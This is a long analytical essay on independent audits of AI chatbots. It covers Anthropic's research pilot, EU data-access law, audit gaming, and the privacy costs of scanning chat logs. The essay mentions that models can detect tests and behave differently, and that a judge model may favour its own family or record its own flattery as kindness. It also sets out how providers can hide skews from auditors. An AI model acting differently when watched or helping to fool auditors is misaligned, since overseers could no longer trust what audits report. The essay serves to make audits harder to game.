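Anthropic paid for all the runs on Claude data and, where necessary, for the trials on WildChat. A Stanford seed grant supported that team's work. The groups had about 60 days to analyse their results and write a first draft, which Anthropic checked for accuracy. Anthropic asked for some corrections to descriptions of its system and has published the exact outputs that the groups received.

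### What the groups learned about Claude

Stanford's paper, from November 2026, seems to be the only full write-up so far. It is mainly about what people do with Claude, but one result is relevant to whether Claude treats groups of users differently. The team tested whether Claude teaches people less often in countries that are less prepared for AI, as measured by an index of government readiness. Claude taught in 67% of the conversations where the user seemed to want to learn something, or 47% of all conversations. Across the 19 countries with at least 2,000 conversations, the correlation between teaching and readiness was only 0.16.

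Shao and colleagues' evidence is weaker than their conclusion that Claude takes on a teaching role at similar rates worldwide. With 19 countries, their measured correlation of 0.16 between teaching and readiness is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. That correlation also would not reveal a country where Claude taught unusually little for some other reason, such as its language.

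The team also looked for friction, meaning anything that slowed the user down, and found it in 49.7% of conversations. They traced 8.3% of these cases to Claude making things up and 28.5% to the limits of what it could do. Those two shares come from the sizes of open-ended clusters, which Anthropic advises against using to measure prevalence. The 49.7% comes from a yes-or-no question, which is a better way to measure prevalence, but nobody has checked that figure against Claude conversations.

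Publishing the data also lets readers check the company's summary. According to Anthropic's announcement, the Stanford team found that over half of Claude conversations involved consequential tasks, such as work that affects other people or is hard to undo. But the paper's figure of 56% excludes the 34% of conversations that had no task with clear stakes, so the share of all conversations is about 37%. Results from a separate question support this reading. They show high-stakes tasks in 7.8% of all conversations, which closely matches the paper's figure of 12% of conversations with a task, or 7.9% of the total.

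In Oxford's early results, people tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. They tended to be more intellectually engaged when its replies were eccentric, and satisfied when it helped in a straightforward way.

These patterns don't show what caused what. Claude's warmth may cheer people up, or cheerful people may get warmer replies. The second would itself be a skew, because people in a bad mood would get colder replies. Users may push back because Claude refused, or Claude may be keeping to its position after they pushed back. A fixed question about which came first would help separate the two. The same model also rated both sides of each conversation, as in the study of vulnerable Claude users, so one rating could have influenced the other.

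METR is measuring how much time Claude Code saves. Claude estimates how long each task would have taken without AI, and METR compares this with the time the task took with AI. Early results suggest that newer models save more time. To test the method, METR compared Claude's estimates with known times from an earlier study of developers, and the two were correlated. But if Claude always estimated twice the true time, the correlation could be perfect and every reported saving would be double the real one. Comparing two models avoids this problem if Claude overestimates equally for both, and if people didn't start giving the newer model different kinds of tasks.

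METR could read the text in an earlier trial of a similar method, which used its own staff's transcripts. Coding agents can generate messages that look human, so METR spot-checked 100 messages classified as typed by a person and found no obvious mistakes (*Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents*, 2026). METR could not repeat this check in the pilot.

### Questions that nobody could check

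Anthropic's own researchers reword their questions over several weeks as they see the results. The outside groups couldn't do this on Claude data, because each new round would have needed another privacy review. They practised on WildChat instead, and some of their questions then didn't work as intended on real Claude conversations.

The Stanford team did more than test each facet on ten conversations. They also ran their questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations and measured how widely the answers were spread across the available categories:

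$$H_{\text{norm}}=\frac{-\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\ln p_k}{\ln K}$$

Here $K$ is the number of categories and $p_k$ is the share of conversations in category $k$. The score is 0 if every conversation falls in one category and 1 if the conversations are spread evenly across the categories. If a question has four categories that hold 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the conversations, its score is 0.68. The four scores in the paper range from 0.75 to 0.80.

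This is useful for finding questions that get the same answer for nearly everybody, but it can't detect wrong answers, because a judge that chose categories at random would score 1. The team also lengthened three rating scales from five points to six because the judge tended to choose the middle value. That change spreads out the ratings but doesn't necessarily make them more accurate.

The Oxford facet shows how hard it is to diagnose a bad question. Anthropic removed it because staff "strongly suspected" that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions, but they couldn't confirm this because the system doesn't let them read the conversations either. Withholding an unreliable result is reasonable, but Anthropic's account of the pilot omits the question's wording, so readers can't tell whether the problem was obvious or whether the answers were also unflattering. Anthropic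 could publish the wording without revealing anything about any user.

A better test set would be Claude conversations that people have agreed to let researchers read. Anthropic already has some, because users submit chats as feedback. Paying Claude users to share ordinary chats would give a more typical sample. If people labelled 300 of these chats and the judge agreed with their labels on 90%, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. An outside group could do this before its main study, without further access to private logs.

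### How independent was it?

The researchers controlled the questions and the conclusions, while Anthropic controlled nearly everything in between.

Anthropic also chose the researchers. Picking people it trusted made sense for a trial, but researchers hoping to be invited back have a reason to avoid embarrassing the company, whatever their contract allows. Nothing suggests that these researchers held back. Anthropic has since invited any interested researcher to apply through a form, but it will still decide who gets access. Having an outside body judge the applications would remove this problem.

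Nobody outside the company can confirm how it drew the samples. The pilot left out business customers on Team and Enterprise plans and everyone using Claude through its programming interface. For Claude Code, it included only consumers who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. There are good reasons for these restrictions, but a skew that affected only office workers on company accounts would not appear in the results.

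The judge is a more serious weakness for studies of Claude's behaviour, because Claude itself read the conversations and decided what it had done in them. If its training has led it to treat flattery as kindness, it will flatter users and then record that flattery as kindness. An auditor could look for this by comparing Claude's verdicts with those of another company's model. Anthropic could run a model with freely available weights on its own servers, so the private text wouldn't have to leave the company. The auditor could then examine the questions on which the two models disagreed most, using conversations that people are allowed to read.

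Anthropic's power to remove clusters matters even if it removes only a small percentage of conversations, because a skew can involve very few of them. In the 6%-against-4% example, with 1% of conversations relevant, a sample of 250,000 would contain about 75 recommendations to group A and 50 to group B. Those 125 conversations are 0.05% of the sample, so a company could hide the whole skew while removing far less than Anthropic did. An auditor can protect against this by asking fixed questions, because Anthropic's reported removals concern only the open-ended clusters. Having an independent reviewer, bound to confidentiality, read whatever the company removed would also help.

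Anthropic pays for the runs, but of the ways outside auditors depend on the company, this is the easiest to end. If each of the Stanford team's 15 facets required a fresh reading of every conversation, the run would have cost about $1,700 at the rate Anthropic estimated in 2024, which a university could afford. Anthropic's staff time is the larger expense, and the company describes the pilot as slow and resource-intensive. That will limit how many groups it can accept, even if others pay for the computing.

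METR was also close to Anthropic in another way. Its proposal resembled work by Anthropic's economists, so Anthropic put the two teams in touch, which it says improved both projects. But if the teams reach the same answer, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they had never spoken.

Despite these weaknesses, the pilot is clearly better than a company's reports about itself. Anthropic let outsiders choose the questions and then published their data, whereas OpenAI chose the question behind its estimate of political bias and published one number.

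### What the law gives researchers

Companies can stop inviting researchers to study their data, but Article 40 of the European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to data from very large online services, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission designated ChatGPT as one of these services on 31 August 2026. According to *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, ChatGPT has until January 2027 to comply, so as of early December 2026 researchers can't yet use Article 40 to obtain its data.

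*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes two ways for outside researchers to get data. Under Article 40(4) of the DSA, vetted researchers can request data that helps to detect systemic risks or assess what the company is doing about them. Under Article 40(12), researchers who haven't been vetted, including those at non-profits, can get data that is publicly accessible on the service's interface. Private conversations aren't publicly accessible, so only Article 40(4) could give researchers access to the logs.

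In July 2025 the Commission adopted a delegated act that sets out the procedure for vetted researchers. It took effect that October. Researchers apply to a national regulator, and the regulator in the country where the company has its EU base decides whether to send the company a formal request. For OpenAI, that country is Ireland. Applicants must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, be able to keep the data secure, and publish their results free of charge. The company can ask for changes to the request if it doesn't have the data, or if sharing it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets.

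Many skews would fit the law's list of systemic risks. A chatbot that served men better than women could affect the right to non-discrimination, a political lean could affect elections, and growing flattery could affect mental well-being. Steering people towards particular products is less clearly covered, though the law mentions consumer protection. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that OpenAI, which had just announced advertisements in ChatGPT across Europe, will have to assess the risks of its advertising system and publish a repository of the advertisements. Auditors could then test whether ChatGPT's ordinary answers favour its advertisers.

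It is less certain that the law covers ordinary conversations, because the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine and many chats involve no web search. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reads the decision as covering only the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information. Euronews reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that responds to users' prompts, including by searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the decision doesn't appear to separate search from chat. They also argue that the chat function may count as one of the "related systems" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

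Under the narrow reading, researchers could ask about the sources ChatGPT cites on an election but perhaps not about how it comforts a bereaved user. The broader reading makes more sense for detecting skews, since a user sees one answer and often can't tell which parts came from a search. The Commission or the courts will have to decide which reading applies.

The law may cover other chatbots through the services that contain them. Before the designation, a Commission source quoted in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* said the conclusion about ChatGPT would have been different if the chatbot were part of a social network, as Grok is. Google's AI Overviews are part of a search engine that the law already covers, and the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using vetted access to study whether they take readers away from news sites. The August decision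 doesn't cover Claude, so Anthropic ran its pilot voluntarily.

The EU's AI Act gives researchers no right of their own to request conversation data. It requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and report serious incidents. The Commission's AI Office oversees these developers and can appoint independent experts to examine a model. In the United States, the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, a 2023 Senate bill aimed mainly at social media, would have given approved researchers access to data from large platforms, but it did not pass.

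Under Article 40, OpenAI would not choose the researchers, but it would still hold the logs and extract the data. A careful request would specify the sample, the judge model, the exact questions and a set of readable conversations for testing the judge. To look for the gap between 6% and 4%, researchers could ask OpenAI to run a named model over 372,000 randomly chosen conversations and return four numbers: the counts of relevant conversations and product recommendations in each group. This would expose far less than handing over transcripts, so it should be easier to justify under data protection law.

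## How can an audit be gamed, and what makes that harder?

Researchers who obtain ChatGPT data under Article 40 will have to trust OpenAI to draw the sample and run the questions properly. Other audits depend on a model judge, or on whoever wrote the conversations. Any of these can distort an audit. Some people would do so deliberately, but honest mistakes can do as much damage.

### Who can distort the results?

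The provider has the most opportunities to game an audit. It can choose a question that its chatbot handles well, such as whether each answer gives both sides, and never ask which side usually comes first. It can also choose which sample to publish. In the 6%-against-4% example, with 1,860 conversations per group, chance typically moves the measured gap about 0.7 points up or down. Without falsifying any data, a provider could draw five such samples, publish only the smallest gap, and so report about 1.2 points on average instead of 2.

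Choosing among definitions has the same effect. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring*, simulated a company that could calculate a required figure in five defensible ways, each typically off by about 4 points in a random direction. By always reporting the most favourable of the five, the company looked about 4.5 points better than it was. A provider that knows an audit's dates can also behave well until the audit ends.

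A model judge can favour its own company's models without anybody intending it. Suppose two companies' chatbots both flatter users in 10% of replies. If the judge catches 90% of the flattery from the rival company's chatbot but only 70% from its own company's, it will report rates of 9% for the rival and 7% for its own. GPT-4o favours its own name when attaching good words to names, which makes this bias plausible, although that task is very different from grading a conversation. Models can also sometimes distinguish tests from real use and behave differently when tested.

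Outsiders can plant conversations to extract secrets or to make a pattern look more common than it is. Anthropic treats the second attack as a threat to the integrity of research, not to privacy, and considers it impractical for the same reasons as the first, including random sampling. But random sampling is a much weaker defense against inflated statistics than against the extraction of secrets. Extracting a secret requires a particular person's conversation to be in the sample, while inflating a rate only requires planting enough conversations, because a random sample will contain planted and real conversations in roughly their original proportions.

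For example, suppose a chatbot has 500,000 relevant conversations with group B during a study and recommends its owner's product in 4% of them. An attacker who planted about 10,600 more conversations, each containing a recommendation, would raise the rate to 6%, and the rate in a random sample would rise with it. The attacker would still have to guess the study's dates and its question. Researchers can limit the damage by capping how many conversations each account contributes and by checking whether the result changes when they leave out new accounts.

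### When the provider recognises the test accounts

Suppose the provider recognises 80% of an auditor's test accounts and gives them clean answers, with the same 5% recommendation rate for both groups. The other 20% of accounts get what ordinary users get. The auditor will then measure

$$0.8\times5\%+0.2\times6\%=5.2\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad0.8\times5\%+0.2\times4\%=4.8\%$$

The 2-point skew now appears as 0.4 points. The required sample is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so a gap one fifth the size needs about 25 times as many conversations, or 46,600 per group. With the original 1,860 per group, the auditor would find a gap only about 9% of the time.

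If the provider recognises a share $r$ of the accounts, the measured gap shrinks to $1-r$ times its true size, and the sample must be $1/(1-r)^2$ times as large to detect it. That is four times as large if the provider recognises half the accounts and 400 times as large if it recognises 95%, and no sample is large enough if it recognises all of them.

An auditor could afford the larger test, since 93,200 conversations would cost about $5,300 at the computing prices used earlier, but that many conversations may be easier to notice. The more serious problem is that the auditor doesn't know $r$. They might find a statistically solid skew of 0.4 points and report it as trivial, when the skew real users experience is five times as large.

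### Three disputes about Facebook and Meta

Social media companies provide the best-known precedents. In February 2020, Facebook gave outside academics a huge dataset about the links its users saw and clicked, through the research consortium Social Science One. The data covered only about half of Facebook's US users, according to the *New York Times* report excerpted in the Social Science Research Council's *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021). Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data* reports that Facebook had accidentally left out all US users with no detectable political leaning, and that dozens of papers had relied on the data. An outside researcher, Fabio Giglietto, found the flaw, according to Feinberg in the *Independent*.

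Facebook acknowledged the error in September 2021 and invited one affected team to redo its work with corrected data. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) report in an addendum to *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data* that fake news made up 7% of clicks in the corrected data, down from 10%, because the missing users clicked on it less. The error had made Facebook look worse than it was, which is some evidence that it was unintentional.

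The corrected figure was still misleading. In a representative sample of Facebook use, only 2.5% of clicks went to fake news. The dataset gave a higher share because it included only links that people had shared publicly at least 100 times, and fake news is more likely to be shared. This rule was part of the dataset's design, but it distorted the figure more than the hidden error did. Researchers who receive a sample need to know how it was selected as well as how large it is.

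The second dispute concerns a collaboration between academics and Meta, Facebook's parent company, during the 2020 US election. The academics had strong formal protections. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms in 2020 Election*, Meta could reject a study design only for legal, privacy or logistical reasons, and it could not censor the findings. In one experiment, from 24 September to 23 December 2020, a random group of Facebook users saw posts in chronological order, while others kept the usual algorithmic feed. The share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed.

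During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the algorithmic feed to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that the paper on the experiment had not reported these changes, so readers could mistake an emergency feed for the normal one. Using another dataset from Meta, they found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% around that time.

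If the changes caused the whole 24% fall and applied throughout the experiment, the algorithmic feed would normally have had only about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one, because $0.591/0.76\approx0.78$. Nearly half of the apparent benefit would then have been temporary. This calculation is rough, and the changes probably had a smaller effect, since the fall began on 3 November, almost six weeks into the experiment. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently.

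Meta replied that it had been transparent with the researchers about what it was doing at the time, and both the company and its research partners said it had no control over the paper's conclusions. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, which excerpts the *Wall Street Journal*, also reports that the editor in chief of *Science* saw no need for a correction. The journal instead published an editorial, Thorp and Vinson's *Context matters in social media* (2024), to inform the paper's readers of the concerns.

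By then, the public knew that Meta had made changes, but not the exact timing or effects of most of them. Bagchi and colleagues don't show that Meta made the changes to influence the study, and the election gave it an obvious other reason. The academics' freedom to publish didn't stop Meta from changing the product they were measuring.

The third dispute is directly about intentions. According to internal Meta documents reported by Reuters (Carrier Management, 2025), staff tried to make scam advertisements "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists". Staff later found fewer than 100 such advertisements in a week, and Japan did not impose the rules on verifying advertisers that Meta had feared. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, called the suggestion that the company had set out to mislead "disingenuous". He told Reuters that fewer scams in Meta's public Ad Library meant fewer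 on the platform. Identity Week reports that scam reports from users had fallen by half.

Removing any scam helps users, but if a company concentrates on the scams that investigators are likely to find, the library stops being a fair sample of what users see. A chatbot audit could become unrepresentative in the same way if the provider fixed only the responses to prompts that auditors were known to use.

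### What can an auditor prove by asking questions?

One way to game an audit is fairwashing, which Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) defined in *Fairwashing* as promoting the false impression that a model respects some ethical values. They built a program to find simple rules that closely match an unfair model's decisions but look considerably fairer. A company could then present those rules as an explanation of its model. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021) found that such explanations can also fit decisions the program never saw, so testing an explanation on new cases may not expose it.

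An auditor can ignore the explanations and question the system directly, but Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, proved a strict limit on what this can guarantee. They assume a finite set of possible questions, each belonging to group A or group B, and a system that answers each one yes or no. The auditor knows each question's group. The gap is the share of group A's questions that get a yes minus the share of group B's, so it lies between −1 and 1. After the audit, the provider may switch to any system that gives the same answers to the auditor's questions.

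If the auditor asked a share $s_A$ of group A's possible questions and $s_B$ of group B's, the difference between the largest and smallest gaps that the new system could have is exactly

$$2-(s_A+s_B)$$

Every question the auditor didn't ask could have either answer. Suppose the auditor asks 10% of each group's questions and both groups get yes equally often. The new system could still say yes to all of group A's other questions and no to all of group B's, or the reverse. The gap between the groups' yes rates could therefore be anything from −0.9 to 0.9, a range of 1.8 out of a possible 2. It makes no difference which questions the auditor picks, so no strategy gives a better guarantee than picking them at random in the same proportions.

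An auditor can ask a chatbot only a tiny fraction of the questions people might put to it, so its answers alone can't certify anything about a provider that is free to change the system afterwards. This is a worst case, and a random sample still gives a good estimate if the system stays the same and answers the auditor as it would anyone else. The theorem also leaves out the fact that a chatbot's answers vary, so getting a different answer to a repeated question doesn't prove that the provider changed anything.

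An audit can be harder to game if the auditor knows in advance roughly what honest answers look like. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies an auditor who has questions with known correct answers and becomes suspicious if the system gets too many wrong. It proves that this fails if the provider knows what the auditor expects, because the provider can then find and give a set of answers that looks both fair and honest, as long as one exists.

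Keeping the expected answers secret helps, but the provider can still hide large gaps between groups. In tests on employment records and photographs of celebrities, manipulated answers concealed gaps of 10 to 20 points. This may be possible because few answers need to change. If a system answers yes for 50% of one group of 500 people and 40% of another, changing 50 answers out of 1,000 closes the gap. Without manipulation, the systems in these tests already disagreed with the known answers in roughly 10 to 20% of cases, so another 5% may not stand out.

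Larger audits, of up to 5,000 cases, eliminated the hidden gap when the task was to detect smiling, which honest systems rarely get wrong. On the other tasks, some of the gap stayed hidden. Recommending office software is more like those tasks, because several products may be reasonable choices, so an unusual recommendation is weak evidence of manipulation.

### A second source of conversations

The most useful defence is a second source of answers that the provider doesn't control. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023) simulated a system that favoured men when predicting who had a high income. On the interface reserved for auditors, it changed 32% of women's unfavourable results to favourable ones, which was enough to pass a standard fairness test. An auditor who also checked 127 of 750 queries against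 the public interface detected the manipulation 70% of the time.

The two sources don't have to match perfectly. In the simulation, the auditor had to guess gender from first names and was right for 94.2% of people. But auditors need to know how often the sources would disagree if the provider were honest. If the provider supplies that figure, it can overstate the normal level of disagreement to hide manipulation.

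Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*, recorded more than 4,000 posts that TikTok and Instagram showed to two test accounts, then looked for the same posts through the companies' official research interfaces. Up to about half were missing. The companies had their own definitions of which posts counted as public, so the gap doesn't show that they intended to mislead. But anyone who used only the official interfaces would have gotten an inaccurate picture of what users saw.

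For chatbots, an auditor could compare donated conversations with those of synthetic users. In the recognition example, the recommendation rate for group A would be 6% in the donated conversations and 5.2% in the synthetic ones. Detecting that difference would take about 13,000 relevant conversations from each source, but the whole four-country panel would supply only about 2,000 for both groups combined. So the comparison can catch a provider that gives auditors a very different chatbot, but not one that makes small adjustments.

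Donated conversations and test accounts can also give different results for innocent reasons. The donated conversations are older, and the chatbot may have remembered things about the donors. Morosini and colleagues point out that auditors can't fully observe or control what real people bring to a platform. A cleaner test would have volunteers turn off the chatbot's memory and ask set questions from their own accounts at the same time as the test accounts do. The provider would then find it much harder to tell the auditor's questions from its customers', although the volunteers would still be a selected group.

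### Secret dates and fixed questions

Unannounced testing prevents a provider from behaving well only when it knows it is being tested. In Burnat and Davidson's simulation, a company reported a figure 12 times and an auditor checked four of the reports. When the company knew which four, it told the truth in those and overstated the figure by 5 points in the rest, and the auditor never caught it. The auditor caught the company in all 30 runs when the dates were secret, whether the company overstated every time or tried to guess the schedule.

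The simulation assumes that the auditor can find out the true figure whenever they check, but an outsider auditing a chatbot can't. Keeping audit dates secret also doesn't help if the provider recognises the test accounts all year round. The law can limit secrecy too, because auditors currently have to notify platforms before an audit, according to the 2025 paper by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues.

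Fixing the questions, definitions and sample size in advance stops either side from choosing a flattering result afterwards. Sample size matters because a false figure from a small sample can fall within the margin of error. In the same simulation, cutting the sample from 1,000 people to 100 widened the auditor's margin of error from 3.1 points to 9.8, so the company's 5-point overstatement could be attributed to chance. Requiring at least 500 people exposed the company at the first check, but the rule would also flag an honest company that had only 100 people to report on.

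The academics in the 2020 election study registered their design in advance, but Meta did not register its changes to the feed. A provider should therefore keep a dated log of changes to its chatbot and give it to auditors, at least after the audit. If the auditor publishes the questions before the test, the provider can prepare for them. The auditor can instead publish a cryptographic hash of the question file, a short fingerprint that doesn't reveal the questions. When the auditor releases the file after the test, anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint.

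### Several judges and proof of the model

Using judges from several companies reduces the risk that one judge's bias towards its own model family decides the result. If three judges each miss 10% of flattering replies and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote misses only 2.8%. But if all three were trained on similar text and miss the same replies, the vote still misses 10%. Agreement between judges from different companies therefore doesn't replace human labels.

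Cryptography could let a provider prove that the model it showed the auditor is the one its customers use. In a zero-knowledge proof, the provider commits to a fixed model, then proves that a given answer came from it without revealing the model. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2025) call the existing cryptographic proposals for fairness audits intrusive and technically restrictive, and say that they have yet to be adopted. Alternatively, sealed hardware, like that behind Google's Recorder results, could provide a signed statement of which program is running. The auditor's computer and a customer's phone could each check that statement before sending a question.

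Either kind of proof would make it much harder to run a separate chatbot for auditors. But a chatbot's answers also depend on its instructions, its memory of the user and its search results, so if a proof covers only the model, the provider could still change the rest. Even if the proof covers the whole program, that program could treat some accounts differently. To rule this out, an inspector would have to examine the code and everything it receives about each account, and repeat this after every update.

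## When does looking for patterns become surveillance?

Several of the checks that make an audit harder to game would require closer inspection of conversations and accounts, and some people object to any such inspection. They argue that a provider can't find a skew in its logs without storing private conversations and having a model read them. A system that sorts a million chats by topic could also pick out the people who wrote them. People who know this may stop asking about an illness, a debt or a political doubt. If so, publishing only totals would do little to prevent the harm, because it comes from the reading and storage.

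Providers take each of these steps, but research on skews doesn't require all of them. It matters most whether a result can be traced back to an account. A provider can use a label on Rosa Delgado's account to ban her, report her to the police or show her an advertisement, which it can't do with a count of product recommendations.

### Does a model have to read everything?

A model judge reads Rosa's question to inform somebody else, whereas the chatbot read it to help her. A provider can answer that its chatbot already had to read every conversation to reply, but the purpose of the reading matters under a theory called contextual integrity. In this theory, privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that suit the setting where someone shared it. *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo, 2026) discusses the theory.

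Sampling is a better answer. Finding the gap between 6% and 4% takes about 372,000 conversations, and ChatGPT handles hundreds of millions a month. At 300 million, the study would need about one conversation in 800. A provider looking for dangerous individuals would miss nearly all of them at that rate, so enforcement pushes it towards scanning everything in a way that research on skews doesn't.

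### From patterns to accounts

Anthropic uses Clio for both jobs. Tamkin and colleagues explain that in safety runs, the company switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and keeps conversations linked to accounts. If a cluster looks suspicious, a few authorised staff may read the conversations. Besides the search-engine spammers, they found a group of accounts that used the same elaborate prompt to draw Claude into sexual role-play, and others that resold access to Claude. Anthropic removed them all. It acted against the role-play accounts because they were working together, and doesn't usually remove an account for a single explicit request.

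Anthropic's monitoring before the 2024 US elections is a more uncomfortable case. Claude picked out conversations about American politics and voting, Clio clustered them, and staff looked through the clusters for abuse. Most of the election-related activity that Anthropic removed was prohibited campaigning, such as writing campaign material. But the same filter gathered conversations from people who wanted to know how the political system works. If the links to accounts were kept, the filter could produce a list of people who talk about politics.

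Anthropic replies that it strictly limits access and takes no automatic action based on clusters alone. It also used Clio to find false alarms in its other safety systems, which had flagged requests for help with CVs and with the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. Correcting such errors means fewer innocent people come under suspicion. Refusing to look for patterns also harms people. The cases in Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) include surveillance systems built to identify and monitor dissidents.

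When Anthropic uses the system for research, its employees get no access to raw conversations, according to Anthropic's help page. But if a study turns up rule-breaking, Anthropic passes the aggregated results to its Safeguards team as standard practice. Those results contain no account names and couldn't identify anyone. However, Anthropic's description of the pilot doesn't rule out running the system on the same topic for safety purposes, so research could lead to an investigation.

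The surveillance objection is mainly about Anthropic itself, but the Imperial College audit didn't address this risk because the threat model Anthropic wrote for it expressly excludes the company's internal use of the system.

### When a provider calls the police

A recent OpenAI case shows how a provider decides whether to report a user. In June 2025 its automated system flagged a ChatGPT account for possible violent activity. Staff reviewed and banned the account but did not tell the police. Police allege that in February 2026 the 18-year-old account holder killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small Canadian town (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*, 2026). About a dozen employees had reviewed the activity and some had wanted to contact the police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a page by Edelson,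 a law firm critical of OpenAI. The company's threshold for reporting was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". It also warned that reporting too readily could distress a young person if officers arrived unannounced.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that the company had since loosened its criteria to recognize that a user may pose an imminent risk without mentioning a target, a weapon or a date. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have reported the account. The company also promised Canadian police a direct contact and said it would periodically review the thresholds in its automated detection. Lower thresholds should catch more real threats, but they also send more harmless people's chats to a reviewer, and users can't see where the thresholds are.

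Later in 2026 OpenAI did report a Florida man who had told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend. The sheriff's office received two months of his messages, without ChatGPT's replies, according to a *USA Today* story relayed by ifeng's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026). He had also been harassing her directly, and in August he pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation. It is hard to argue that OpenAI should have kept quiet, but this was not aggregate analysis, because the output was one man's messages.

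American law lets companies voluntarily disclose user data in an emergency but doesn't set a standard for when they should, according to Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026). OpenAI reports threats to others but not self-harm, and another company could choose a different rule. Brinsa, a technology executive, writes in the blog post *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026) that Anthropic has made two police referrals within six weeks without publishing a threshold. One of the referrals concerned an alleged threat to Anthropic's own chief executive.

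OpenAI made more than 200 law enforcement referrals in the third quarter of 2026 but gave no baseline for judging that number, as Rijo (2026) points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*. OpenAI said in January that it had 800 million weekly users, so that is about one referral for every 4 million users. The number of referrals doesn't show how many people's chats staff read before making them. If the detector wrongly flagged only one user in 100,000, reviewers would have to look at 8,000 innocent people's chats.

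### When a court wants the logs

Unlike a police referral, which begins with something a user wrote, a lawsuit can expose the chats of people who have done nothing to attract attention. In November 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations to the *New York Times* and other news organisations, which are suing it for copyright infringement. The conversations were a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024 and excluded business customers, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025).

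In its objection, OpenAI (2025) proposed an alternative similar to the methods used to study skews. OpenAI would search the sample for passages matching the publishers' work, hand over those conversations, and use classifiers to count what people did in the rest. The publishers had estimated that 0.001% to 0.006% of conversations contained their material, or 200 to 1,200 of the 20 million in the sample. OpenAI also argued that removing names and contact details still leaves medical facts, finances and trading strategies. It pointed out that the court had let the *Times* withhold its own chat logs.

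Wang decided that the other conversations were relevant too, because they bear on OpenAI's defence that people mostly use ChatGPT for things that don't infringe copyright. To protect users, she relied on the removal of identifying details, a court order restricting access, and a cut in the number of logs at issue from tens of billions to 20 million. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders on 5 January 2026 (National Law Review, *When Chats Become Evidence*, 2026) and rejected OpenAI's privacy argument (ABA Journal, *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*). In March, Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million more logs, from before it introduced a filter against reproducing copyrighted text (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026).

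A company's opponent in court, like an auditor, can reasonably want the text itself because it has cause to distrust the company's own counts. In July 2026 the publishers asked for sanctions, accusing OpenAI of deleting logs and concealing for two years that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They also say that OpenAI had already collected about 78 million anonymised conversations for internal use, and that the 20 million it produced were so heavily redacted that the court called them unusable (both claims reported in Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT*). The case was still awaiting a summary judgment ruling in November (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

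The dispute supports the premise about storage more than the one about reading. OpenAI holds tens of billions of logs for reasons other than research on skews, and researchers could delete their sample as soon as the judge model had labelled it. But if a company keeps a collection for research, a court could demand that too, even with the names removed.

### Chats as material for advertising

Companies can use conversations to target advertising without a court order or any suspicion of the user. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, for American adults on its Free and Go plans. Depending on the user's settings, it can choose advertisements based on the current topic, past chats, ChatGPT's memory of the user and how the user responded to earlier advertisements. In a policy update dated 30 April, OpenAI disclosed that it may also receive information from advertisers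 about what people bought. PPC Land (2026) notes that OpenAI has kept to its promises not to sell users' data and to keep conversations private from advertisers, who see only total views and clicks.

Those promises limit what advertisers learn, not what OpenAI learns. A skew study and an advertising system might both classify a conversation as being about invoicing software. The study only adds the conversation to a count, while the advertising system uses the topic to select which ads Rosa sees next. So even if no person ever reads her chat, the surveillance objection applies much more to personalised advertising than to a skew study.

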